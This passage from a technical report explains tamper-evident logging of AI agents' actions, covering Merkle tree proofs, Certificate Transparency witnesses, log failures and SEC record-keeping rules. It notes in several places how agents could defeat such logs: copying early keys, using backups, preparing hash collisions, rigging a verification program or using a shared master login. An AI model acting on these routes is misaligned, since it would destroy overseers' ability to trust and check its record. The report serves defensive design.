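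Whoever runs the trusted computer could use K(1) to forge the log, so an outside reader has to trust that operator too. Later schemes replace the tags with digital signatures, which readers can check but can't create.

With the basic method, the intruder can still truncate the log to entry 1. They can't add entries after that, because the next one would need K(2), but a log that stops early looks much like one from a machine that crashed. Some later schemes combine all the tags into a single running value and erase the separate ones, so the intruder has no valid tag for a shorter log.

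All these schemes depend on step 4. An agent that has controlled the machine from the start can copy K(1) before the first entry and derive all the later keys from it. It can then rewrite any part of the log with tags that the trusted computer will accept. Nothing in the finished log shows whether the machine erased its keys.

An agent could also get an old key without planning ahead. If a routine backup copies the machine while K(500) is in use, anyone with that backup can forge every entry from 500 onward. Whoever sets up forward-secure logging has to keep the keys out of all backups, and at the firm the infrastructure agents run the backups.

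Crosby and Wallach point out that if a method assumes a logging machine is honest until it fails, there is no reason to check a new entry. Entries made while the machine is honest are fine, and the method gives no guarantees about later ones. Their own design instead requires the log keeper to prove repeatedly to auditors that it is behaving correctly.

### Merkle trees

A hash chain makes such proofs large. To check one payment against the last hash of the day, a customer has to follow the chain from that payment to the end, which for the firm means an average of 5 million links. Even if the chain contains only a 32-byte hash of each entry, that comes to 160 megabytes. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach put the figure at 40 million hashes, or about 800 megabytes with the 20-byte hashes they used.

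They replaced the chain with a Merkle tree. A program hashes each entry separately, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until only one hash is left. In the tree below, T(3) is the hash for entry 3, and T(3–4) covers entries 3 and 4. The first four entries are those in the invoice log, and the other four concern an order for £40 of stationery.

```
                         T(1–8)
                  /                  \
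            T(1–4)                    T(5–8)
           /      \                  /      \
      T(1–2)      T(3–4)        T(5–6)      T(7–8)
      /    \      /    \        /    \      /    \
   T(1)  T(2)  T(3)  T(4)    T(5)  T(6)  T(7)  T(8)
```

The program computes the bottom row and the rows above it slightly differently:

- For an entry, T(3) = H(0, entry(3)).
- For a pair, T(3–4) = H(1, T(3), T(4)).

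The 0 and 1 stop anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a log entry. The single hash at the top, T(1–8), is the root, and it commits to every entry, as the last hash of a chain does. The log's custodian usually signs the root together with the number of entries, and this signed statement is called a checkpoint.

#### Proving that an entry is in the log

Suppose the supplier has the root T(1–8) from an earlier checkpoint and wants to confirm that entry 3, the payment, is in the log. The custodian sends the entry and three hashes: T(4), T(1–2) and T(5–8). The supplier then does the following:

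1. Hash the entry to get T(3).
2. Combine T(3) with T(4) to get T(3–4).
3. Combine T(1–2) with T(3–4) to get T(1–4).
4. Combine T(1–4) with T(5–8) to get a root, and compare it with the one from the checkpoint.

If the two roots match, entry 3 is in the log with exactly this text and in this position. If the custodian had changed £8,200 to £820, T(3) and every hash that depends on it would be different. To hide the change, the custodian would have to find substitute hashes that still led to the old root, which would mean finding two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

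The supplier doesn't need to see the other seven entries, so in a dispute the firm can prove one payment without handing over other customers' data. However, the proof includes T(4), the hash of a neighbouring entry. If that entry is short, a reader might guess its contents and check the guess against the hash. Adding a random value to each entry before hashing prevents this.

This proof, called an inclusion proof, needs one hash for each level below the root. Eight entries make three levels, and each doubling of the log adds one more. The firm's 10 million daily entries fall between 2<sup>23</sup> (about 8.4 million) and 2<sup>24</sup> (about 16.8 million), so a proof needs about 24 hashes. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof takes 768 bytes, less than the entry itself. If one tree held a year's 3.65 billion entries, a proof would need only 32 hashes, or 1,024 bytes.

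#### Proving that the log has only grown

An inclusion proof links an entry to only one root. A custodian could still issue a root for the true log on Monday and a root for a rewritten log on Tuesday, then give valid inclusion proofs for each. An auditor therefore needs a consistency proof, which shows that the later log contains everything in the earlier one, unchanged and in the same order. Crosby and Wallach call it an incremental proof.

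Suppose the auditor has the root from when the log had six entries. Entries 7 and 8 did not exist yet, so the program used a fixed "empty" marker in their place:

old root = H(1, T(1–4), H(1, T(5–6), empty))

With all eight entries, the calculation becomes:

new root = H(1, T(1–4), H(1, T(5–6), T(7–8)))

The custodian sends the auditor T(1–4), T(5–6) and T(7–8). The auditor computes both roots from these and compares them with the roots in the two checkpoints. If both match, the first six entries are the same in both versions.

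The proof works because the same values must give the correct root in both calculations. If the custodian rewrote entry 2 after the old checkpoint, the original T(1–4) would give only the old root, and the altered T(1–4) would give only the new one. Deleting or replacing entry 6 would cause the same mismatch with T(5–6). The auditor can therefore detect recomputation or truncation that affects entries covered by the old checkpoint, without downloading the log.

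The auditor needs only two checkpoints for this comparison, but has to know that other readers received the same ones. A custodian could maintain two trees and show each to different people, so logs also need outside witnesses. A Merkle tree also can't show whether an entry was false when it was first recorded.

#### Searching the log without missing an entry

An investigator often wants a list, such as every payment above £5,000, and needs to know that the custodian left nothing out. Crosby and Wallach address this by adding a label to each hash in the tree. For payments, the label would be the largest amount below that hash, and the program includes the labels when it computes the hashes above them.

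In the eight-entry tree, T(5–8) has the label £40, so the investigator can rule out four entries without seeing them. T(1–4) has the label £8,200, so the custodian must open that half and show which entry the amount came from. The custodian produces entry 3 and the zero labels for T(1–2) and T(4), which contain no payments. The investigator recomputes the root from the hashes and labels. A custodian who had hidden a matching payment would have to show either a label above £5,000 with no payment to account for it or a root that did not match.

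The labels have to be right when the entry goes in. If the harness labelled the £8,200 payment as zero, the search would miss it, so somebody needs to check labels against entries soon after the program writes them. The firm also has to choose the labels before it starts the log, because it can't use a tree with labels for amounts to prove that a search by supplier is complete.

Crosby and Wallach use the same labels to show that an organisation deleted only what its rules allowed. The custodian deletes a branch but keeps its top hash and label, which show that the branch contained nothing of the type it had to keep. In a test on 4 million log events, they deleted everything except the 1.92% of events that came from one computer. The remaining tree, including proofs, was 2.29% of its original size. But the custodian can no longer produce proofs for checkpoints that fall inside a deleted branch,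 so auditors have to finish using those checkpoints before the deletion.

### Speed and storage

Crosby and Wallach tested their design on 4 million events from thirteen university servers, replayed 20 times to make 80 million. Signing took up 83% of the processing time. Moving the signing to other processors raised the rate from 1,750 to 10,500 events a second. They estimated that signing only one checkpoint for every 16 events would allow about 17,000 a second. Each new root covers all earlier entries, so the next signed checkpoint also covers the events logged since the last one.

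The prototype produced 8,600 inclusion proofs a second for recent events, which were still in memory. For events scattered through the whole log, it produced only 32 a second, because it had to fetch each one from a 2009 hard disk. Those proofs averaged 3,100 bytes. They are larger than the firm's 768-byte proofs mainly because they include search labels and a second path through the tree, to the newest entry.

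The tree took up 13.6 gigabytes, nearly as much as the 14.0 gigabytes of log text. The firm's tree would be smaller relative to its log because its entries are longer. Without labels, a tree over 10 million entries has about 20 million hashes, which take up 640 megabytes a day, or about 6% of the log.

The 2026 system by Bindschaedler and colleagues combines a hash chain with a small Merkle tree for every 100 events. On a current Apple computer, recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log. About one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds, because the program then had to complete a tree and sign a blockchain transaction. At those speeds, the firm's log would need about an hour of processor time a day, most of it for these slower events. The researchers expect a production system to submit that transaction in the background. Each event took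 up 512 bytes, compared with 272 in the plain log, and much of the difference came from recording more detail about each action.

The two systems ran on different hardware and did different work, so their speeds can't be fairly compared. Both would easily keep up with the firm's log, so concern about speed is not a good reason to leave entries unlinked.

### When signatures and hashes age

A dispute may begin ten years after the payment, and the methods that protected the log may be weaker by then. If somebody finds a way to work out private keys from public ones, they can sign a new version of an old log and put any date on it. A forgery made in 2036 would pass the same check as a genuine signature from 2026, so a court could not tell them apart.

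Crosby and Wallach's prototype, for example, used SHA-1 hashes and 1,024-bit DSA signatures. In 2017, researchers published two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. DSA has almost disappeared from secure web connections, according to Valsorda's post for cryptography engineers, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026).

An attacker who wants to use a pair of files like the one from 2017 has to create both versions together, before one of them goes into the log. Matching the hash of an entry that somebody else wrote is much harder. But an agent that writes its own entries could prepare such pairs, so a log of agents' actions should stop using a hash function as soon as anyone can produce such pairs for it.

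The remedy is to renew the evidence before the old method fails. RFC 4998, an internet standard from 2007, describes two ways to do it:

- If a signature method is ageing, the archive gets a new timestamp, made with a stronger method, that covers the old one. The new timestamp shows that the old signature existed while forging it was still impractical.
- If the hash function is ageing, the archive has to hash all the original records again with a new function and timestamp the results together with the old evidence.

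Renewing a signature involves very little data, but rehashing means reading every entry. Ten years of the firm's logs would be 36.5 terabytes, which would take about 20 hours to read at 500 megabytes a second. Rehashing is also possible only if the firm still has the original entries.

The archive can't make up for a missed renewal later. If it timestamps a signature after the method has been broken, the timestamp proves only that the signature existed on that day, and someone could already have forged it by then.

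### The December 2026 announcements

Renewal became more urgent in December 2026. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that three US cybersecurity agencies announced on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and are not publishing their methods, so the effect on log signatures is unknown. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than intended.

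Outsiders have tried to work out which algorithms are weak. Valsorda examined which methods the US National Security Agency told operators to look for in advice published on 2 December. The list included most 256-bit elliptic curves but not RSA, an older signature method, so Valsorda concluded that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. ECDSA with the P-256 curve and Ed25519, two very widely used signature methods, depend on such curves.

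Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) fits that reading. Google plans that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will no longer trust certificate authorities, the bodies that vouch for websites, if their keys use P-256. Google did not explain why it chose that date, and neither the agencies nor the two AI companies have confirmed Valsorda's conclusion.

The newer methods look safer. NIST (2026) assessed research results that Anthropic had reported and remains confident in its post-quantum standards, and Anthropic and OpenAI also described those standards as unaffected. But a method designed to resist quantum computers can still be unsafe. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an AI-found attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that no production system was using.

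If Valsorda is right, the parts of a log that would be damaged are its signed checkpoints and timestamps. Hash chains and Merkle trees don't use elliptic curves, and a root hash that an outsider already holds is useful without a signature. The firm therefore doesn't have to wait for the algorithms to be named. It can ask outsiders now to hold copies of its old roots and signatures, and get new timestamps under one of NIST's post-quantum standards. Ten years of daily roots would take up about 117 kilobytes.

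## Certificate Transparency and the use of outside witnesses

Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of the certificates that identify websites, is the largest working example of a log that outsiders can check. Work on it began in 2011, after a break-in at a Dutch company whose own logs could not show what the intruder had done.

### What DigiNotar's logs could not show

When a browser opens an encrypted connection to google.com, the server sends a certificate, which is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to that site. The signer is a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust to check who controls a site. Any of the hundreds of authorities can sign a certificate for any site. In 2011, a site's owner had no reliable way to find out if an authority had done so without permission.

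DigiNotar was one of these authorities. *Black Tulip*, the final report by the security firm Fox-IT (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), dates the break-in to 17 June 2011 and the first false certificate to 10 July. Staff discovered some of the false certificates on 19 July, when they repaired a routine test that compared certificates with back-office records. They revoked the ones they could find, and by the end of the month they thought they had contained the intrusion.

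They had missed a certificate for Google's sites, which somebody used for weeks to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 users, almost all in Iran. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"* (Prins, 2011) reports that the interception came to light in late August because Chrome warned a user in Iran, who posted about it on a Google forum. The certificate's serial number was missing from DigiNotar's records, but Fox-IT later recovered it from a deleted database file.

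Fox-IT never established how many false certificates there were. The eight servers that issued certificates kept their logs on their own disks, and the intruder had administrator rights on them. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found several problems:

- The logs listed 531 false certificates, but the investigators could recover only 333 of them.
- The databases contained 236 serial numbers that had no obvious link to a log entry or a recovered certificate.
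- On the server that issued certificates for the Dutch government, somebody, presumably the intruder, turned logging off for eight hours on 2 July.
- The logging software signed its files, and the files on either side of that gap passed the signature check.

The intruder could also have copied the databases and logs, issued certificates, and then restored the copies, removing all the evidence. The investigators concluded they could infer nothing from the absence of suspicious entries. Browser makers and other software companies therefore had to stop trusting nearly all of DigiNotar's certificates, including ones that appeared to date from before the break-in. The exception was a group used for card payments, because signing those required a smartcard that DigiNotar said had been in a vault the whole time. Fox-IT noted that an offline record of when the other smartcards were in use might have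 cleared other groups too.

Records on other machines were more useful. The firewall's log had 112.8 million entries for June and July, and showed which servers had connected to the intruder's addresses. DigiNotar also ran a service that browsers use to check whether a certificate is still valid, and the service's log revealed the scale of the interception. One web server's log showed that the intruder had once connected from an address in Iran without the usual proxy, and corrected the mistake five seconds later.

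### How a certificate gets into a public log

Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, set out a system in which the authority's own records no longer have to be the only ones. In its usual form, it works like this:

1. A certificate authority sends a preliminary version of the certificate to several logs.
2. Each log's software checks that the certificate comes from an authority the log accepts. It immediately returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, usually 24 hours.
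3. The authority puts these promises into the final certificate and gives it to the website's owner.
4. The log's operator adds the entry to a Merkle tree and signs a new checkpoint.
5. A visitor's browser checks the signed promises and refuses the certificate if it has too few.
6. Domain owners, or monitoring services that work for them, read the new entries and look for certificates that nobody requested.

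Each check is aimed at a different party:

| Who checks | What they check | Whose misconduct they can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Log operator | That an accepted authority signed the certificate | People who submit junk |
| Browser | That the certificate carries enough promises | An authority that skipped the logs |
| Auditor | That promised entries are in the tree, and that the tree has only grown | The log operator |
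| Domain owner or monitor | That somebody entitled to the certificate asked for it | The authority that issued it |

These checks don't prevent an authority from issuing a false certificate. An intruder like the one at DigiNotar could still make one for Google, but would have to place it in public logs for browsers to accept it. Google could then find it there without relying on anything stored at DigiNotar.

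The browser checks only that the log's operator signed a promise to add the certificate, because checking the log itself would slow down the connection. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) point out in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* that an attacker with the keys of one authority and two logs could sign a false certificate and two promises, then never add the certificate to either log. Browsers would accept it, and no domain owner would see it.

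Chrome has required logging for all new certificates since 2018. Chrome and Safari now require promises from two logs for certificates valid for up to 180 days, and from three for longer ones. Firefox began requiring two on desktop computers in February 2025 and on Android that November. Browsers enforce these rules even when a certificate authority breaks them by accident. *CAs are issuing broken certificates again* describes certificates that failed on Apple devices because they relied on DigiCert logs that Apple did not yet accept.

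### Why hash proofs do not expose a split view

The 2013 design relied on readers to catch a log operator who showed different people different things by comparing the root hashes they had received, but it didn't ensure that anyone would compare them. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) acknowledges that a log can defeat the audits by presenting inconsistent views, and concludes that readers have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

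The illustrative firm could do the same with its log of the £8,200 payment. Entry 2 correctly records in tree A that an agent changed the supplier's bank account number, but in tree B it records that the agent only viewed the number. The firm gives tree A's checkpoints to its auditor, who can inspect the supplier file, and tree B's to the supplier, who can't inspect it.

Every hash proof succeeds for both readers. The auditor can confirm that the true entry is in tree A, and the supplier can confirm that the false one is in tree B. The next day both trees have grown, and the firm can give each reader a valid consistency proof. Each proof only connects a reader's checkpoint to an entry or a later checkpoint in the same tree, so neither reader can tell from the proofs that another tree exists.

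If the auditor and the supplier compared checkpoints for the same number of entries, they would find two different roots, both signed by the firm. That would be strong evidence against the firm, but the auditor and the supplier may never be in contact. Engineers call the exchange of checkpoints between readers "gossip", and it is still unreliable for web certificates. Andrew Ayer, who works on the monitoring service Cert Spotter, wrote in a mailing-list thread about closing a log that Google's feed of checkpoints was not dependable enough for this purpose (Valsorda, *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*, 2026).

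### What a witness does

A witness compares checkpoints so that readers don't have to find each other to do it. It stores the latest checkpoint it has signed for each log. To get a new checkpoint signed, the log's operator sends it to the witness with a consistency proof. If the proof shows that the log has only grown, the witness adds the time, signs the checkpoint and stores it in place of the old one. Otherwise, it refuses to sign. Readers accept a checkpoint only if enough of the witnesses they have chosen have signed it.

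Witnessing requires little data and adds little delay. For a year of the firm's entries, a consistency proof needs at most 33 hashes, or about 1 kilobyte. Even if the firm sent a checkpoint every minute, each witness would receive about 1.5 megabytes of proofs a day. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda added three witnesses to a small directory of encryption keys and found that they delayed each new checkpoint by less than a second. Syta and colleagues combined signatures from 8,000 simulated witnesses in about two seconds, though a private firm would hardly need that many.

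An operator could also deceive a reader more simply, by presenting a genuine checkpoint from three weeks ago to hide everything added since. The reader can detect this by checking the time on a witness's signature. The first version of Valsorda's monitoring tool would have accepted the old checkpoint, and Valsorda later added a check of the time.

Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that witnesses never read the entries. The firm could therefore use witnesses without showing them customer data, but they would sign checkpoints even for a log full of false entries.

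### How many witnesses it takes to pass a false view

Suppose that the auditor and the supplier each require signatures from any three of the same five witnesses. It may seem that three witnesses would have to be dishonest for the firm to deceive them, but one is enough:

| Witness | Signs tree A, for the auditor | Signs tree B, for the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 (dishonest) | Yes | Yes |
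| 4 | No | Yes |
| 5 | No | Yes |

The firm shows tree A to witnesses 1 and 2, and tree B to witnesses 4 and 5. All four follow the rules, because each sees only one tree and that tree only grows. The two trees need six signatures between them and there are only five witnesses, so at least one witness must sign both.

More generally, if readers require k signatures from n witnesses, at least 2k − n witnesses must sign both trees. If that number is zero or less, the firm can create a split view even if every witness is honest. If more than n − k witnesses are offline, no new checkpoint can get enough signatures.

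| Witnesses (n) | Signatures required (k) | Witnesses that must sign both trees | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | None | 7 |
| 10 | 7 | 4 | 3 |

Adding a witness without raising the number of required signatures weakens the protection. For example, requiring signatures from three of four witnesses is safer than requiring them from three of five. Syta and colleagues cite the general rule that a system needs 3f + 1 participants to withstand f that may lie or stop responding, so a log needs four witnesses to withstand one bad one and seven to withstand two.

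Readers don't all have to require the same number of signatures. Valsorda discusses a rule of three signatures out of ten, and warns that monitors must then regularly see signatures from at least eight. Three and eight add up to more than ten, so the two groups always share a witness. At the firm, the supplier could accept any three signatures out of five while the auditor insisted on all five. Showing them different trees would then require three witnesses to sign both, but a single offline witness would delay the auditor.

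The same arithmetic applies if the firm rewrites yesterday's entries. If all five witnesses signed yesterday's checkpoint, three would have to break the rules by signing the altered version. If only three signed it, the other two have no record that contradicts the altered version, so the firm needs just one more signature. That signature could come from an honest witness that lost its latest checkpoint when it restored its storage from an old backup.

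These numbers also hold only if different people control the witnesses. Transparency.dev reports that custodians in various places hold 15 small witness devices, but that a single team, TrustFabric, is responsible for all of them. Valsorda's demonstration requires signatures from two of three witnesses, and one of the three belongs to Geomys, Valsorda's organisation, which also runs the directory. By the formula, Geomys could create a split view alone. An organisation that deploys agents should therefore not count its own witness toward the number required.

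More witnesses would not help if an attacker could forge their signatures. The 2013 standard has logs sign with either RSA or P-256, and witnesses commonly use Ed25519. Valsorda suspects that P-256 and Ed25519 are no longer safe. A reader could still ask each witness directly for its stored root, over a connection that doesn't depend on the same elliptic curves.

### How certificate logs have failed

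Certificate logs fail regularly, even though experienced organisations run them. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures from 2016 to 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log.

| Failure | Number | Fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Promised to add a certificate and never did | 6 | 6 |
| Added certificates late | 5 | 0 |
| Offline for several days | 5 | 3 |
| Signed inconsistent checkpoints | 4 | 4 |
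| Lost data | 1 | 1 |
| Had an inconsistent entry | 1 | 1 |
| Lost control of the private key | 1 | 1 |

Ayer attributes only one failure to a security compromise. Most of the rest came from the design of the software, and two came from cosmic rays, which can flip a bit in a computer's memory. A single flipped bit matters in a Merkle tree because the operator may be unable to correct the entry without contradicting a published checkpoint. In 2016, an operator accidentally reused a live log's key for a test log and so signed two different trees with it. This produced the same evidence a reader would see in a deliberate split view.

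For this reason, it makes sense to judge a log by its output. According to *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, Chrome responds to nearly every kind of log incident as if it were intentional. This policy is practical because each certificate has promises from more than one log. When DigiCert lost control of its CT2 log's key in May 2020, it stopped adding entries to the log but expected existing certificates to keep working because they also had promises from other logs (DigiCert, 2020).

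Someone has to check a log's signed promises. Feisty Duck's *Sabre CT log issued invalid SCTs* reports that a log called Sabre returned promises with invalid signatures during an outage. Some certificate authorities put these promises into certificates for live websites without checking the signatures.

### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

In a case from September 2025, the logs worked as intended, but Cloudflare, the company with the most reason to check them, was not paying attention. Cloudflare is a large internet infrastructure company that runs a public service at the address 1.1.1.1, which translates website names into network addresses. Devices can encrypt their connection to this service, which relies on a certificate for 1.1.1.1. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued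 twelve such certificates without permission between February 2024 and August 2025.

Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal tests and had entered the wrong address. It revoked nine of them before anyone complained publicly, the first after 33 minutes. The other three were still valid on 3 September 2025, and the oldest of those had been valid since 24 May. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

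All twelve were in public logs, and Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice them. It operates certificate logs itself and offers customers a service that warns them about unexpected certificates. Cloudflare says its own monitoring failed in three ways:

- The system did not send alerts about certificates for IP addresses.
- The filtering was too weak for the number of certificates that the company manages, and staff could not review them all by hand.
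- Because the alerts were so noisy, the company had not turned them on for all its domains.

Someone posted about the certificates on the forum Hacker News on 1 September. Cloudflare then received private reports on 2 and 3 September, but its staff misjudged both. It began to investigate only after a public report on a mailing list on 3 September, more than 18 months after the first certificate was issued. Cloudflare replied 34 minutes after that report, and Fina had revoked the last three certificates by the next morning.

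*Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) listed the three valid certificates on another public mailing list. By the next day, others had replied with more suspect certificates from Fina, including one for an Oracle address and several for addresses that exist only inside private networks.

The discovery also depended on luck, as Cloudflare says. Microsoft's software trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Firefox, Apple and Android did not. Most programs that look up addresses don't require proof of logging, so Fina's certificates could have worked in some of them without appearing in any log.

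### The move to static logs

The original design became expensive as the number of certificates grew. Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, spent nearly a million dollars a year on cloud services for its older logs, mostly on large databases (Aas 2025, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*). Readers who tried to download everything sometimes overloaded the logs, and operators responded with limits that slowed all the monitors.

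The newer design, Static CT, stores the tree as ordinary files of 256 entries or hashes each. The files never change once full, so an operator can put them in cheap storage and serve them from a cache. The log's software also waits until a certificate is in the tree before it returns a signed promise. This matches Ayer's main recommendation and removes the delay during which operators have lost or forgotten certificates. Ayer estimates that this change, together with better storage and safer configuration, would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures.

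Let's Encrypt planned to stop writing to its older logs on 30 November 2025 and shut them down on 28 February 2026. Ristić (2025) reports in *Waiting for Static CT Logs* that Tuscolo, the first static log, costs about $10,000 a year, which suggests that smaller organisations could now run logs. At that time, five organisations ran the logs that held most of the world's certificates.

The firm would need to consider scale from the start. In *DigiCert working to address log issues* (2025), DigiCert recommended closing an older log at 1.25 billion entries because it had never tested the software beyond a billion. The firm's agents would produce 1.25 billion entries in 125 days.

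Cheaper logs still need monitors to read them, and there are few monitors. When the operators of Tuscolo took one of its logs offline on 19 January 2026, Chrome still listed it as usable. Ayer noticed the problem within about a quarter of an hour, in the thread *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*. But the log had issued no new checkpoints since the previous week and nobody had complained, so Ayer suspected that no active monitor checks whether checkpoints are recent. The operator of another monitor said it no longer had the resources to keep up with some of the 2025 logs.

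### What carries over to logs of agents' actions

The firm could use witnesses with little change, because they don't need to see the entries. It could also require the log to store and sign an entry before confirming it, and treat every inconsistency as serious even when a software fault is the likely cause. But Certificate Transparency relies on three conditions that most agent actions don't meet.

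Certificates are public, but the firm can't publish what its agents read in customers' files. Valsorda's key directory offers a partial solution by replacing each email address in its log with a value that only the directory's operator can compute but anyone can check. Users can get the value for their own address and find their entries without learning who else is listed.

The firm could give the supplier such a value for its own account. However, the supplier would have to search the whole log, which would be almost a gigabyte a day at the 96 bytes Valsorda uses for each entry. The entries would contain only hashes, so the supplier would still need to get the text from the firm. If the firm said it had lost the text, the supplier couldn't tell whether that was true.

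Certificate owners also have a reason to check the log. The supplier would want to know that somebody had changed its bank details, but few of the firm's 10 million daily entries concern one outsider so directly. If an agent deletes a backup or widens its own access rights, outsiders are unlikely to ask about it. The firm would have to pay somebody to check, and that person would face the same problem of noisy alerts that Cloudflare failed to overcome.

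Finally, browsers refuse certificates that are not logged, but a bank will carry out an £8,200 payment whether or not the firm has logged it. A gateway that already holds each payment until it has stored the log entry could also wait until enough witnesses had signed a checkpoint covering that entry. That would probably add about a second to each payment, and someone other than the infrastructure agents would have to run the gateway. But only the firm sees the change to the supplier's bank details, so no outside party could refuse it.

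## Keeping records for the required time: SEC Rule 17a-4 and the EU AI Act

Witnesses can expose a log that somebody has rewritten, but they hold only hashes and can't supply the original text, so somebody has to keep the entries themselves. In some industries the law sets how long they must be kept and in what form. One of the most detailed examples is Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which covers broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or on their own account. The EU AI Act's rules on keeping logs are specific to AI systems, but they require much less and do not take effect until December 2027 at the earliest.

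### What brokers have to keep

Rule 17a-4 applies to listed types of business record, whether a person or a program produced them. The current text, *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, is in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations. The list has no category for AI agents' logs, but an agent could produce most of the records on it.

| Record | Minimum period | How an agent might produce one |
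|---|---|---|
| Daily records of trades, and customers' ledgers | 6 years | It places an order and the trade goes through |
| Business messages sent and received, and any approvals of them | 3 years | It emails a customer |
| Powers of attorney and other evidence of authority to trade for a customer | 3 years | It files a customer's consent to automated trading |
| Records of the terms of an account | 6 years after the account closes | It signs up a customer |
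| Reports that review accounts for unusual activity | 18 months | It checks a day's trades |
| Compliance and supervision manuals | 3 years after last use | It drafts a new version |
| Articles of incorporation and minute books | The life of the business | It takes the minutes |

For the first two years, most of the three-year and six-year records must be in an easily accessible place.

If the illustrative firm were a broker-dealer, Rule 17a-4 would probably cover only some of its 10 million daily log entries. An email to a customer is clearly a business message, but a log entry for opening a file probably isn't a record of any listed type. A note from one agent to another about a customer's order is harder to classify. The rule covers "inter-office memoranda and communications" about the business, which would include such a note between two employees, so a cautious broker would keep the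 agents' notes too.

Software could sort the entries, but it would make mistakes, and the firm could afford to keep everything. Six years of the whole log comes to about 22 terabytes, or 44 with a backup, which would cost under $900 a month at an assumed monthly price of $20 a terabyte. Privacy is a better reason to sort than cost, because without sorting the firm would hold six years of whatever its agents had read in customers' files.

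The rule also doesn't require brokers to keep every version of information that changes through the day as securities come and go, according to the law firm WilmerHale's guide *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022). An agent could therefore correct a figure many times before evening, and the broker might have to keep only the last version. Anyone who wanted to know what the agent did in between would need the agent's own log.

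### Write-once storage and the audit-trail alternative

Until 2022, brokers that kept these records electronically had to store them "exclusively in a non-rewriteable, non-erasable format", which the industry calls WORM, for "write once, read many". Brokers kept the records themselves, and the dishonest ones had the strongest motive to change them. The law firm Carlton Fields, in *FINRA Fines Firms for WORM Problems*, traces the requirement partly to concern about dishonest brokers who altered or destroyed order tickets to conceal fraud.

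Another law firm, Davis Polk, writes that many brokers had long seen the write-once requirement as an unnecessary expense with little benefit. In October 2022 the SEC added an alternative, and brokers can now choose either method. The SEC said the new option would let many brokers meet the rule with their existing business systems.

A broker that chooses the alternative must keep a complete, time-stamped audit trail for as long as it has to keep the record. The trail must include:

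- every change to the record and every deletion of any part of it;
- the date and time of each action that created, changed or deleted it;
- "if applicable, the identity of the individual" who did so;
- anything else needed to show that the record is authentic and to re-create the original.

Suppose an infrastructure agent changes the record of the £8,200 payment to £820. In an audit-trail system, the database shows £820, but the trail has the old amount and the time of the change, so an examiner can restore the original. In write-once storage, the agent can't change the first record and can only add a second, so the examiner finds both.

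An audit trail protects a record from everyone who works through the ordinary system, but in many databases the trail is just another table, which an administrator can edit. An administrator who edits both the payment record and the trail leaves a false but consistent history. Such a system arguably breaks Rule 17a-4, because its trail is no longer complete, but an examiner may have no way to notice. The rule does not require a firm to have a separate person run the trail, use a hash chain, or give an outsider a copy of the latest hash.

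Write-once storage protects records from administrators as well, if none of them can remove the lock. Brokers that choose it must also run an audit system that accounts for what goes into storage and any changes, and keep the audit results for as long as the records themselves.

Under either method, the system must automatically verify that its processes for storing and keeping records are complete and accurate. The firm could do this with a program that counts and hashes the entries leaving the harness each hour, then compares them with the entries in the archive. The program would detect a file lost on the way, but not an action the harness never recorded. The infrastructure agents that install the program could also make it report a match even when the entries differ.

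### Naming an agent in the audit trail

The rule does not define "individual", which in legal English normally means a human being. That wording made sense when people made most of the changes. Elsewhere, the rule requires brokers to keep manuals on supervising each "natural person" associated with them.

When an agent changes a record, a broker could decide that no individual made the change, so the requirement does not apply and the field can stay empty. The words "if applicable" partly support this reading. But then the trail would not show which of 5,000 agents made the change, or even that an agent made it.

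The broker could instead enter the name of the person responsible for the agent. At the firm, that would probably be one of the two engineers. If the firm divided all its agents' actions between them, each engineer's name would appear on 5 million entries a day, nearly all for actions the engineer had never seen. This is worse than an empty field, because a reader would think a person had made a decision.

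The last item on the rule's list is probably a better guide. It requires any other information the trail needs to keep the record authentic and reliable, and it isn't limited to people. A trail that can't distinguish one agent from another would hardly meet that standard. The firm could record the agent, its session and the credential it used. It could also record, in separate fields, who assigned the task and who approved the change, entering "none" where nobody did.

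These fields can identify who acted only if each agent and engineer has separate credentials. If all the infrastructure agents share one service account, the trail will show the same name for each of them. The engineers' shared master login causes the same problem, and an agent that obtained it would appear in the trail as an engineer.

### Executives, outside parties and cloud providers

Regulators also need a way to get records from a broker that can't or won't produce them. According to Davis Polk, the old rule required a broker to employ an outside party that could download the records and had promised regulators access to them. The broker also had to keep a duplicate copy in separate write-once storage.

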